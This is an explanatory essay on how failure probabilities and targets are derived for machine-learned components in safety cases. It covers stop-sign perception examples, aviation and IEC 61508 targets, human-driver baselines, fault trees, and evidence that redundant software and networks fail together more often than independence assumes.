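# Where the failure probabilities in quantitative AI safety cases come from

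## What a failure probability means for a learned component

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The United Kingdom formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying it to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026, and built it around a safety case.

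A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, for instance that a car is acceptably safe on certain roads, and breaks it into smaller claims until each one is directly supported by evidence, such as a test report. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents such cases for robots with learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

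A car might use a camera and a neural network to detect stop signs. Its safety case must then include a claim about how well the network does this, but the claim need not contain a number. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, explains that the draft UN regulation set no quantitative performance requirement; manufacturers have to show that the vehicle is free from "unreasonable risk". A quantitative safety case makes a top-level claim about probability, for example that the car has less than a one-in-a-million chance of driving through any given stop sign. Supporting that claim requires a failure probability for the network, and engineers have long disagreed about whether software can have one.

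### Random and systematic failure

Failure probabilities are undisputed for hardware, which fails through physical processes such as corrosion and wear. No one can predict when a particular relay will fail, but engineers can divide the number of recorded failures among thousands of relays by their total hours of service, then apply that rate to the next relay of the same make. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, describe this as long-standing common practice and add that there is no practical equivalent for new software.

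Software does not wear out. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Morgan, 2018) reproduces the definitions. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documents can remove it. The distinction is less clear than it looks, since Morgan finds the hardware definition incomplete and raises the case of stray photons that disturb a bit in memory. If the stop-sign software misreads a certain image today, it will misread the same image tomorrow, and so will every copy of it in every other car.

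Under some standards, software should not be assigned a failure rate. DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, contains a warning that developing software to a given level of rigour does not give it a failure rate that a safety assessment could use like a hardware rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes this warning with approval. Aviation engineers therefore use stricter development processes for software whose failure would have worse effects. The automotive standard ISO 26262 rests on the same principle, as Kaindl and Kramer point out.

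### A probability over inputs

The argument for giving software a failure probability is decades old. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield et al. (2011) recall colleagues who thought it meaningless to speak of software reliability because software fails systematically. They answer that "systematic" only means that a program which has failed in certain circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances recur. Nobody knows beforehand which circumstances these are or when they will occur in use. A failure probability expresses that uncertainty, even if the program is completely deterministic.

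A neural network fits this description well. Once training has ended and the network no longer changes, it is a fixed function: the same image always yields the same answer. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from that fact in work on aircraft at NASA's Ames Research Center, and obtains a failure probability by letting the inputs arrive at random:

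P(failure) = Σ P(x) · e(x), summed over all possible inputs x

Here P(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and e(x) equals 1 if the network errs on x and 0 if it does not. All the chance sits in P(x). Dong and colleagues give the same definition with an integral in place of the sum, since they treat images as continuous, and present it as an extension of the "probability of failure on demand" that reliability engineers already use for conventional systems. Both papers interpret the result as a long-run frequency. Feed the network an endless stream of inputs drawn according to P(x), and the share of wrong answers settles at this value. (A language model that picks its words partly at random needs one change: e(x) becomes the chance of a bad answer to the prompt x, anywhere between 0 and 1.)

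As a made-up example, suppose the camera encounters only four kinds of stop sign, and the network always detects two of them and always misses the other two.

| Kind of input | e(x) | Frequency in a dry southern city | Frequency in a northern town in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign in daylight | 0 | 0.9500 | 0.80 |
| Clean sign in rain at night | 0 | 0.0490 | 0.17 |
| Sign with low sun behind it | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.01 |
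| Sign half covered in snow | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| **Failure probability** | | **0.001** | **0.03** |

In the city the sum is 0.0008 + 0.0002 = 0.001, or one missed sign in a thousand. In the town it is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, which is thirty times as many, even though the network is the same. A real network will detect some snowy signs and miss some clean ones, so each row uses the fraction of its kind that the network misses instead of 0 or 1. The rest of the calculation is the same.

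A column of frequencies like those in the table is an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system will meet in use. It differs from the operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which the system is designed. Sidley notes that the draft UN regulation requires manufacturers to describe that domain in detail, including lighting, speed limits and other road users. The domain defines which conditions are allowed but not how often they occur, so the city and the town can both lie inside it while their failure probabilities differ by a factor of thirty.

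Narrowing the domain changes the failure probability. If the manufacturer rules out snow-covered signs, the last row disappears, the other frequencies rise slightly so that they still sum to 1, and the town's figure falls from 0.03 to 0.01/0.98, or about 0.0102. The lower figure assumes the car can detect when it has left its domain. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that such a detector may itself depend on machine learning, in which case it will make errors that can also threaten safety.

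The toy case also resembles problems in real systems. The National Academies report shows photographs of stop signs in ordinary and harsh conditions, and explains that a network trained on the ordinary ones would have difficulty with the rest. Training tends to reach a low overall error rate by accepting more errors on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones, so the error rate rises when rare cases become common. Developers of medical imaging often run into this when they train a system on patients at a university hospital and then install it in a hospital that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas.

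Daniels and Tudor remain unconvinced by the whole approach. They argue that the usual statistical models assume the chance of success is the same at every run, which is not true of most programs. They give two good examples. A program with a 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter wraps around to zero. A program that mishandles leap days, started on March 1, 2016, would have run without fault for 35,040 hours, through February 28, 2020, and failed the next day.

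The example of the counter needs memory that persists from one run to the next. The kind of network that Pai considers has none, because its answer depends only on the current image, though the software around it may well have some. The leap day example is more serious. The failure probability is still defined, since February 29 has a frequency like any other day, but anyone who treated four years of records as a fair sample of the inputs would get an unreliable estimate. So the objection has a lot of force against claims to know a fixed network's failure probability, and less against the claim that it has one.

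### Per demand, per hour, per mile

Counting failures requires a definition of failure, and researchers define it differently. Kaindl and Kramer call a single wrong answer an error and reserve "failure" for a component that can no longer do its job. Pai counts every wrong answer as a failure. Dong and colleagues distinguish errors that create danger, such as labeling a red traffic light green, from errors that only hurt performance, such as labeling a green light red.

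Whether failures are counted per image or per taxi operation matters just as much. Pai describes a system that warns pilots on the ground when they approach a No Entry sign. It examines twelve images in a row and confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection. Pai's requirements allow the network to miss the sign in 10% of single images, but limit failures of the twelve-image decision to fewer than 2 in every 10,000 taxi operations.

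Failure probabilities for learned components come in several units. "Per demand" refers to each occasion on which the system has to act, which for the camera means each stop sign. Vehicle engineers also count per mile, aviation engineers per flight hour, and for a language model the natural unit is the query. Converting from one to another takes a second number, the count of demands per hour or per mile. Suppose the car in the southern city passes two stop signs a mile at an average of 25 miles an hour. Then

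0.001 per sign × 2 signs per mile = 0.002 per mile

0.002 per mile × 25 miles per hour = 0.05 per hour

or one missed sign in every twenty hours of driving. Strictly, the product is the expected number of misses. It comes close to the probability of at least one miss as long as it stays small; for the fifty signs in that hour the exact probability is 0.049, if the misses are independent, meaning that one miss makes another neither more nor less likely.

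It is easy to get the unit of a failure probability wrong. Pai takes a budget of 4 failures in 10,000 flights from an earlier analysis and halves it because an average flight involves two No Entry signs. The result is labelled "per flight" in one passage and "per taxi operation" in another, but only the second label fits the calculation, if each taxi operation involves one sign. The unit can also determine whether a system meets a standard. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four levels, with separate bands for systems that act on demand and systems that run continuously. In the bands as Daniels and Tudor print them, a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand falls in the strictest level, while 10⁻⁵ per hour is too high even for the most lenient.

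### Three statements that sound alike

A claim such as "We are 99% confident that the network misses fewer than one stop sign in a thousand" contains two probabilities, and a reader is likely to add a third without noticing.

The one in a thousand is a failure probability. It concerns the road: how often the camera meets a sign that the network misses.

The 99% is statistical confidence, which is how often the testing procedure would reject a system worse than the claimed bound. In the standard example, from Bishop and colleagues, a system survives 4,602 demands without failure, and its assessor may then claim a failure probability below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence. A system that failed once in a thousand demands would survive a test of that length only about one time in a hundred. Running more tests can raise the confidence but doesn't change the system's failure probability. The 99% also doesn't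 mean that the camera works 99% of the time, which would make the network look far worse than claimed.

Argument confidence is the probability that the top claim in the safety case is true, given the argument and the evidence. Many readers mistake the 99% for this, but argument confidence also depends on everything the test took for granted. In their example, Bishop and colleagues list two such assumptions: that the test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use, and that whoever or whatever judges the results recognises every failure. If all 4,602 test signs came from the southern city, the 99% would be correct for the city but worthless for the northern town, and testing another 10,000 signs from the city would not help. Bishop and colleagues write that doubt about assumptions lowers confidence in the claim, but that the reduction is generally hard to quantify and likely to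 require expert judgement.

The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s shows how these statements can be hard to separate in practice. The original requirement was that the software of the main protection system should fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the rest of the plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted the plant on that basis. Extensive testing supported the weaker figure at high confidence only after licensing. The failure probabilities were written down to a power of ten without the assessors' confidence in them, and Bishop and colleagues, looking back, could find no clear answer to how confident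 the assessors had been in the figure they accepted, or how far they had fallen short on the one they gave up.

Nobody can list every image the stop-sign camera could capture, along with how often each occurs, so the sum in the definition can't be calculated directly. The failure probability in a safety case has to come from another source.

| Source of the number | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Testing | Count failures on inputs drawn as in real use and compute an upper bound. |
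| Prior belief | Start from a distribution of belief about the failure probability and update it with test results. |
| Reweighting | Measure error rates condition by condition and weight them by the operational profile. |
| Simulation | Produce rare, dangerous situations on a computer and scale the results by how rare they are. |
| Extrapolation | Infer how often a language model gives an output too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. |
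| Expert judgement | Ask people who know the subject, through a structured procedure. |
| Standard or target | Take the highest failure probability that a rule permits and treat it as achieved. |
| No traceable source | State a figure without a derivation that anyone else could check. |

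## Where the required number comes from

A failure probability for the stop-sign network means little without a target, the highest failure probability that a regulator, standard or developer allows. Aviation authorities derived theirs from the accident rates of the 1960s. Many engineers in other fields use the bands of IEC 61508, and researchers who study automated vehicles usually start from the safety record of human drivers.

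### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation has the most explicit scale. It appears in the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how a manufacturer can show that a large airplane's systems are safe enough. Engineers first list the airplane's failure conditions, which are harmful states that one or more failures or errors can cause, and classify each by its effects. The worse the effects, the lower the average probability per flight hour that the FAA accepts.

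| Failure condition | Typical effects | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ |

Manufacturers do not have to calculate anything for minor conditions. The FAA gives 10⁻³ for reference and considers that current airplanes meet it through ordinary industry practice.

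The strictest figure goes back to Concorde. By the FAA's account, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They reasoned that on Concorde all such accidents together should stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking that limit meant adding up the probabilities of every hazard on the airplane, which turned out to be onerous and somewhat impractical. So the regulators assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

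10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives much the same derivation in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and acknowledges that the figure of a hundred conditions is an arbitrary assumption. The assumption matters because an airplane with a thousand such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have a total of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is the whole accident rate that the British started from.

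The FAA also says in words that a catastrophic condition should not be expected to occur during the entire life of all airplanes of one type. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 airplanes and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. Together they fly 90 million hours, so a condition at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would occur 0.09 times on average, and probably never. A hundred such conditions would together occur nine times on average. The FAA cautions that its values are not accident-rate goals or expectations. It has kept them since Concorde because airplanes' safety in service has remained acceptable.

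The number is only one part of the method behind that safety record. The method also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A computed probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if service experience indicates that the condition can occur. However, the FAA may accept a result up to three times higher as being "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

The calculation excludes some causes of accidents. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots or mechanics. If the crew can recognise a warning and has time to respond, the analyst may assume that they respond correctly. The FAA uses probabilities only for hazards it calls "statistically controllable", and a separate process covers software errors.

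### The bands of IEC 61508

The four levels of IEC 61508 are called safety integrity levels, and they apply to safety functions such as an automatic shutdown. Level 4 is the strictest. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the bands:

| Level | Functions needed rarely: failures per demand | Functions needed often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
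| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The stop-sign network in the southern city misses one sign in a thousand. The camera passes fifty signs an hour, so the right-hand column applies. If every missed sign is dangerous, the network has 0.05 dangerous failures per hour, five thousand times the limit even for level 1, although its miss rate per sign looks like level 2.

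IEC 61508 supports the use of statistics for software more than DO-178C does. Daniels and Tudor, who disapprove of this, note that it highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at level 4, although another part of the standard states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

The levels are also used in AI as a rule of thumb. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists the target failure rates of several standards to show AI designers the order of magnitude they have to meet. It concedes that reading the levels as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice, and quotes the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, under which the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data". This use of the levels seems reasonable as a first guide to scale, but it gives no evidence that any particular AI system achieves those rates.

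### Human drivers as the baseline

For automated vehicles the usual comparison is with people. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, give the US figures for 2024: 39,345 deaths over 3.3 trillion miles, or 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. In the units of the previous section that is

1.2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile × 25 miles per hour = 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

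at the modest speed of the imaginary car. This is 300 times the aviation limit for one catastrophic failure condition, but that comparison is unfair, because the road figure covers every cause of death in traffic. Against the 10⁻⁷ per hour that the British regulators allowed for all of an airplane's systems together, it is three times as high. Even that comparison is loose, since one figure counts deaths and the other counts accidents.

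The baseline changes over time. In 1976, 3.35 people died on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so a car "as safe as a human driver" by that year's standard would be almost three times as deadly as the 2024 average.

The required number also depends on which roads are included. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of an automated fleet in San Francisco that compared its early test areas with its later commercial service across the county. Human drivers had fewer police-reported crashes per mile in the early areas than in the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the fleet drove more in dense districts, where crashes are more common, and the human baseline for the streets it used rose to over 30% above the county rate. Suppose human drivers average 100 crashes over some distance in the county, and so over 130 on the fleet's streets. A fleet with 115 crashes over the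 same distance does worse than the county average but better than human drivers on the streets where it operates. The second comparison is fairer because it accounts for differences in crash risk between streets, but it also means that the target changes whenever the company changes its service area.

Then someone has to decide which crashes count. Researchers have built human baselines from police reports, insurance data, dashboard cameras and studies that record ordinary people's driving, which capture different events. A fleet could meet a baseline for deaths without meeting one for all police-reported crashes, or the reverse. It is especially hard to decide whether to count crashes in which another driver hits the automated car from behind. Kusano and other researchers examined about 57 million miles of automated driving and found notable differences between automated and human-driven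 cars in how such crashes came about. Excluding these crashes would ignore the possibility that the automated car's behaviour contributes to them, but including them counts some crashes against the car that it could not have avoided.

Outsiders can't easily check these choices. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles driven, so the mandatory reports alone don't give a crash rate. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for the robotaxi company Waymo, know of no company besides Waymo that has released both crash data and detailed mileage for its fleet. They recommend that companies publish their benchmarks in advance, which would at least make it harder to choose a baseline after seeing the results. They also ask whether matching the status quo is enough or whether society expects more of a machine that does all the driving, which no baseline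 can settle.

### Why aviation software gets a level

The FAA gives a practical reason for handling software separately. Engineers traditionally found design errors by testing a system exhaustively or inspecting it. This still works for simple systems, but complex ones have too many states. Their developers may instead use development assurance, a planned set of activities for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, design and implementation.

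DO-178C scales these activities to the possible harm using five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. Levels A to D each have a list of objectives covering planning, requirements, development, verification and change control. The lists are longer at higher levels, which DASA, Australia's military aviation regulator, says provides greater confidence in the software. The counts in the table are from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

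| Software level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | FAA limit for that condition, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 10⁻⁹ |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 10⁻⁷ |
| C | Major | 62 | 10⁻⁵ |
| D | Minor | 26 | 10⁻³ |

The limit in the last column, which is not part of DO-178C, applies to the failure condition as a whole, whatever the cause. The software level does not give the software a share of that limit. Dividing it among components is a separate calculation.

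### From the level to a failure rate

DO-178C warns against reading the table from left to right and concluding that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. People who work with the standard do present levels and failure rates together, however. *DO-178C Guidance*, by Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, has a table with a column headed "Failure rate" beside the levels. *Beyond Tradition* (2023), a paper on using agile development under DO-178C, describes a component's failure rate as one of the things that determine its level.

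The inference has some logic behind it. More checking should leave fewer faults, and fewer faults should mean fewer failures. The trouble is in turning "fewer" into a rate. One fault on a common input can do more harm than fifty on inputs that never occur. The objectives do not track the rates either. Going from Level B to Level A adds two objectives, while the limit for the failure condition becomes a hundred times stricter. (The bare counts leave something out, because some objectives also require an independent check.)

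Evidence from experience could fill the gap, but little is public. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) examined the previous version of the standard, 22 years after its publication, and found no public data on the defect rate of Level A software, let alone on the difference between levels. He cites only one comparison, in which Andy German used static analysis, which examines code without running it, and found no significant difference in anomalies between Level A and Level B. This doesn't prove the two levels are equally reliable, since an anomaly in the code may never cause a failure, but it also doesn't support a claim that their failure rates differ by a factor of a hundred.

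Daniels, who does not oppose the standard, also presents the best argument for it. More than 22,000 certified jets were in service when he wrote, and no one had attributed the loss of an airplane in passenger service to software failure. He calls this "a comforting and surprising result". The computer scientist John Rushby, whom he quotes, thinks the approach works, probably because its rules grew out of experience and people follow them diligently. Rushby adds that the industry's safety culture and conservatism may also help.

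The record is impressive, but it is hard to turn into a failure rate for software. Pilots and backup systems prevented some accidents. When a unit that supplies air and motion data failed on a Boeing 777 and upset the airplane in flight, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. The record also depends on what counts as a software failure. In most incidents in a collection that Daniels consulted, the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances that nobody had foreseen. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which happened after his paper, fit the same pattern. Software acting on a faulty sensor reading pushed the nose down, as designed. A process for implementing requirements correctly offers limited protection against unsafe requirements.

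Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify existing open-source software to Level D. A second team would verify the same software to Level C, then do the extra work for Levels B and A. The experimenters would count the defects found for the effort spent at each level. He thought a study of software already in service would be better, but doubted that industry would release the data or that the data existed.

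A more modest defence claims confidence in the software's safety without claiming a failure rate. In a project called Explicate '78, NASA's Langley Research Center wrote out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit, and the FAA published the result. The argument has to show that the software performs its function with a "level of confidence in safety that complies with airworthiness requirements". Regulators do not always accept even this claim on the basis of the process alone. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA refuses to rely entirely on development assurance and quality assurance where a single shared error could disable all of an airplane's flight controls.

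So the evidence supports the claim that aviation's whole system of design, assurance and pilots has worked well, but it doesn't show that a piece of software has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ just because its developers met 71 objectives.

### Rules for learned components

Learned components make this inference even weaker. Development assurance aims to find and remove errors, but a neural network normally still makes some errors after its developers have done everything right. The National Academies report warns that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect. It says the usual process also fits badly because the training data effectively serve as the specification and can never cover every combination of inputs. Formal methods, which prove properties of a program mathematically, do not yet scale to large networks, so developers must rely on testing.

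The automotive industry has responded by supplementing ISO 26262, which deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, with other standards. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how the main standards fit together. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well they can control it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, which sets the rigour of development much as a software level does in aviation.

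A car can also be dangerous when nothing has malfunctioned, for example when the camera network works as designed but can't make out a sign against a low sun. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI and gives guidance on making convincing safety claims for it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case.

| Document | Main requirement or guidance | Failure probability fixed for a learned component |
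|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A process whose rigour depends on the hazard | None |
| ISO 21448 | An argument, with testing, that the function's limits create no unreasonable risk | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety claims for AI, built on the two standards above | None |
| UL 4600 | A safety case | None |
| UN regulation on driverless vehicles, adopted June 2026 | A safety case | None in the draft |

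Rule-makers are moving toward safety cases deliberately. Many certification schemes ask for detailed conformance to a standard, but for new technologies, rule-makers increasingly set high-level objectives and leave open how a developer shows that the system meets them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates of safety arguments for autonomous systems for Britain's defence laboratory, draw this distinction. They place UL 4600 among the objective-based approaches, along with the British specification PAS 1881 and work for NASA and the FAA.

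This makes sense when nobody yet knows which development steps make a neural network safe. It also makes compliance less informative about failure rates, because two companies can both satisfy UL 4600 with safety cases that rest on different targets or on no numerical target. A company that wants a number has to choose one and defend it. In San Francisco, that number could change by 30% depending on whether the company uses the county average or a figure for the streets where its cars drive.

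## Splitting a target among components and combining their failure rates

A target usually applies to a whole function, such as stopping at stop signs, to which several components contribute. To work out how often each component is allowed to fail, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches down into the failures that could cause it.

### AND gates and OR gates

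Gates connect the levels of the tree. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough to cause the event above. Under an AND gate, all of them have to happen. Suppose the imaginary car also carries a digital map of stop signs. It drives through a sign if its brakes fail, or if the camera misses the sign and the map lacks it too. The camera network misses one sign in a thousand, as in the southern city. Let the map lack one in a thousand, and let the brakes fail at one stop in ten million. Then

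camera AND map: 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

that OR the brakes: 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

If the target is one in a million per sign, the car narrowly fails to meet it. Engineers can also start from the target and work out how often each component may fail. Subtracting the brakes' share from the target leaves 9 × 10⁻⁷, and dividing that by the map's 10⁻³ gives the camera a maximum failure rate of 9 × 10⁻⁴. Other splits would also work. For example, if the map had a tenth as many missing signs, the camera could miss nine signs in a thousand. Dong and colleagues search systematically for hazards in robots, then use fault trees to break down the targets. They write that there should be no fixed answers yet on how to do this for learned components.

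Adding failure rates at an OR gate never understates the risk, however the failures are related, but multiplying them at an AND gate is correct only if the failures are independent. For example, a temporary stop sign at roadworks is missing from the map and may also look odd to the camera. If the camera missed exactly the signs that the map lacks, both would fail at one sign in a thousand instead of one in a million, even though each component's own failure rate would be unchanged.

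A fault tree also needs failure rates as inputs. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) compares several car architectures using rates that it assumes "for presentation purposes", and it treats the function blocks as free of systematic faults. These assumptions are reasonable for comparing designs, but the results are of little use for estimating the failure rate of a real car with a learned component, because such a component's errors are mostly systematic.

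Even a measured perception error rate has to be converted into a collision rate, because most perception errors are harmless. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), written partly at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, counts a collision only when an error coincides with a critical driving situation. Using records of ordinary driving on German highways, it finds that the perception error rate must be below 10⁻⁵ to achieve a million hours between collisions.

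### Twelve images of one sign

Pai's aircraft braking system illustrates the downward calculation well. The top event is a malfunction of the alert to the pilots, a minor failure condition with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. OR gates below it lead to a faulty cockpit indication, hardware failures and the braking controller, which depends on the sign detector. Pai follows aviation practice by leaving errors in conventional software out of the tree, but departs from it by including the learned detector. He assigns the detector the figure of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation described earlier.

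Since the detector needs six detections in twelve images, it fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. Let m be the miss rate per image. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives

P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) · mᵏ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of twelve. For m = 0.1 the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the whole sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. The sum reaches the full 2 × 10⁻⁴ at a miss rate of about 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing and at most 0.124 in the long run.

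Under the formula, doubling the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2 makes failure nearly eighty times as likely. Pai corrects an earlier analysis of the same system, which used a Poisson distribution and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of five detections. Under the binomial formula, that combination fails four times in 10,000, twice the budget.

The larger problem is the assumption that the images fail independently. In Pai's example, the aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second and has to detect the sign from 85 metres away. The pilot's three-second reaction takes up 46 metres and braking another 20, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for all twelve images. Low sun or dirt on the sign will hardly change in that time, so either would affect all twelve images in much the same way.

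Pai concedes that successive images are correlated and that the binomial model's conditions are not met, but he argues that the requirements are still valid. He says that random errors lie between the best case, a detector that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong, and that requirements derived from the budget meet that budget "by construction". He uses the model only to set requirements. To verify that the finished system meets them, engineers must use realistic sequences of images and may not assume independence.

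To test this defence, suppose the detector misses 1% of signs, perhaps badly faded ones, in every image of them, and misses 9.1% of the images of all other signs. Its average miss rate is still 0.1, so it meets the per-image requirement. But it fails on at least one sign in a hundred, which is fifty times the budget.

Without independence, as many as 17% of signs could end in failure, because a miss rate of 0.1 means 1.2 misses per sign on average, and each failure takes at least seven (1.2/7 ≈ 0.17). To guarantee the budget from the miss rate alone, the miss rate would have to be below 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 7/12, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is more than 800 times stricter than 0.1.

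The argument from random errors fails because a real detector can easily be worse than random and still meet the per-image requirement. Pai is still right about verification, because his list also directly limits failures of the twelve-image decision. A test that counted whole approaches to signs would reveal the problem with the detector in the example. That test would be the evidence for the safety case, and the figure of 0.1 would only guide the people training the network.

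### Multiplying sensors

Companies also rely on independence between sensors. Mobileye divides its perception system into one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each subsystem has to detect every critical object on the road. To estimate how likely the whole system is to miss one, the company multiplies the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, developers can then validate each subsystem with tens of thousands of hours of data, whereas a system that combines sensor data early would need hundreds of millions.

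*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives a numerical example of the same argument. If each subsystem fails once in 10⁴ hours, the two together fail once in 10⁴ × 10⁴ = 10⁸ hours. Multiplying hours by hours gives square hours, but the calculation makes sense in terms of probabilities. If each subsystem fails in one hour out of 10,000, both fail within the same hour once in 100 million hours.

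Mobileye's most careful version, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), does not require full independence. It has three subsystems, and the car treats a situation as safe if at least two of them do. For any two subsystems, it assumes

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

where c = 1 covers full independence and a larger c allows some shared failures. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, the majority misses it with probability at most 3cp², since there are three possible pairs. False alarms, which can cause dangerous braking, add the same again, so the total is at most 6cp². With c near 1, a target of 10⁻⁹ then takes on the order of 10⁵ test examples per subsystem instead of 10⁹.

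The paper defends a small c on physical grounds. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but differently. The camera misses real objects, while the lidar picks up reflections from particles and reports objects that aren't there. These are good reasons to expect different sensors to share fewer failures than two cameras would. But they don't give a value for c, and the saving depends on it.

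### How often errors coincide

In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers similarly hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program and the computer took a majority vote, one team's mistakes would rarely matter. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986, in an experiment described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026). Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a missile-launch decision program from the same specification, without communicating. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Later work traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

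Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and obtained 48 versions that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Majority voting still helped. Single versions failed 387 times on average, while groups of three failed 131 times on average, and about two thirds of all possible groups never failed.

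But if failures had been independent, as the product rule assumes, voting would have cut the average number of failures by a factor of more than a thousand instead of three. The 115 coincidences expected under independence, spread over the 1,128 possible pairs, come to about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, so it should have failed about 0.3 times in a million.

Neural networks that do the same task also share errors. For two networks with the same failure probability p, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive the approximation

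P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

where ρ is the correlation between their failures, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs and measured correlations between 0.57 and 0.74. Separate training data lowered the correlation most, while a different network design made hardly any difference. In another experiment they penalised shared errors during training. This brought the correlation below 0.3 but also cut average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

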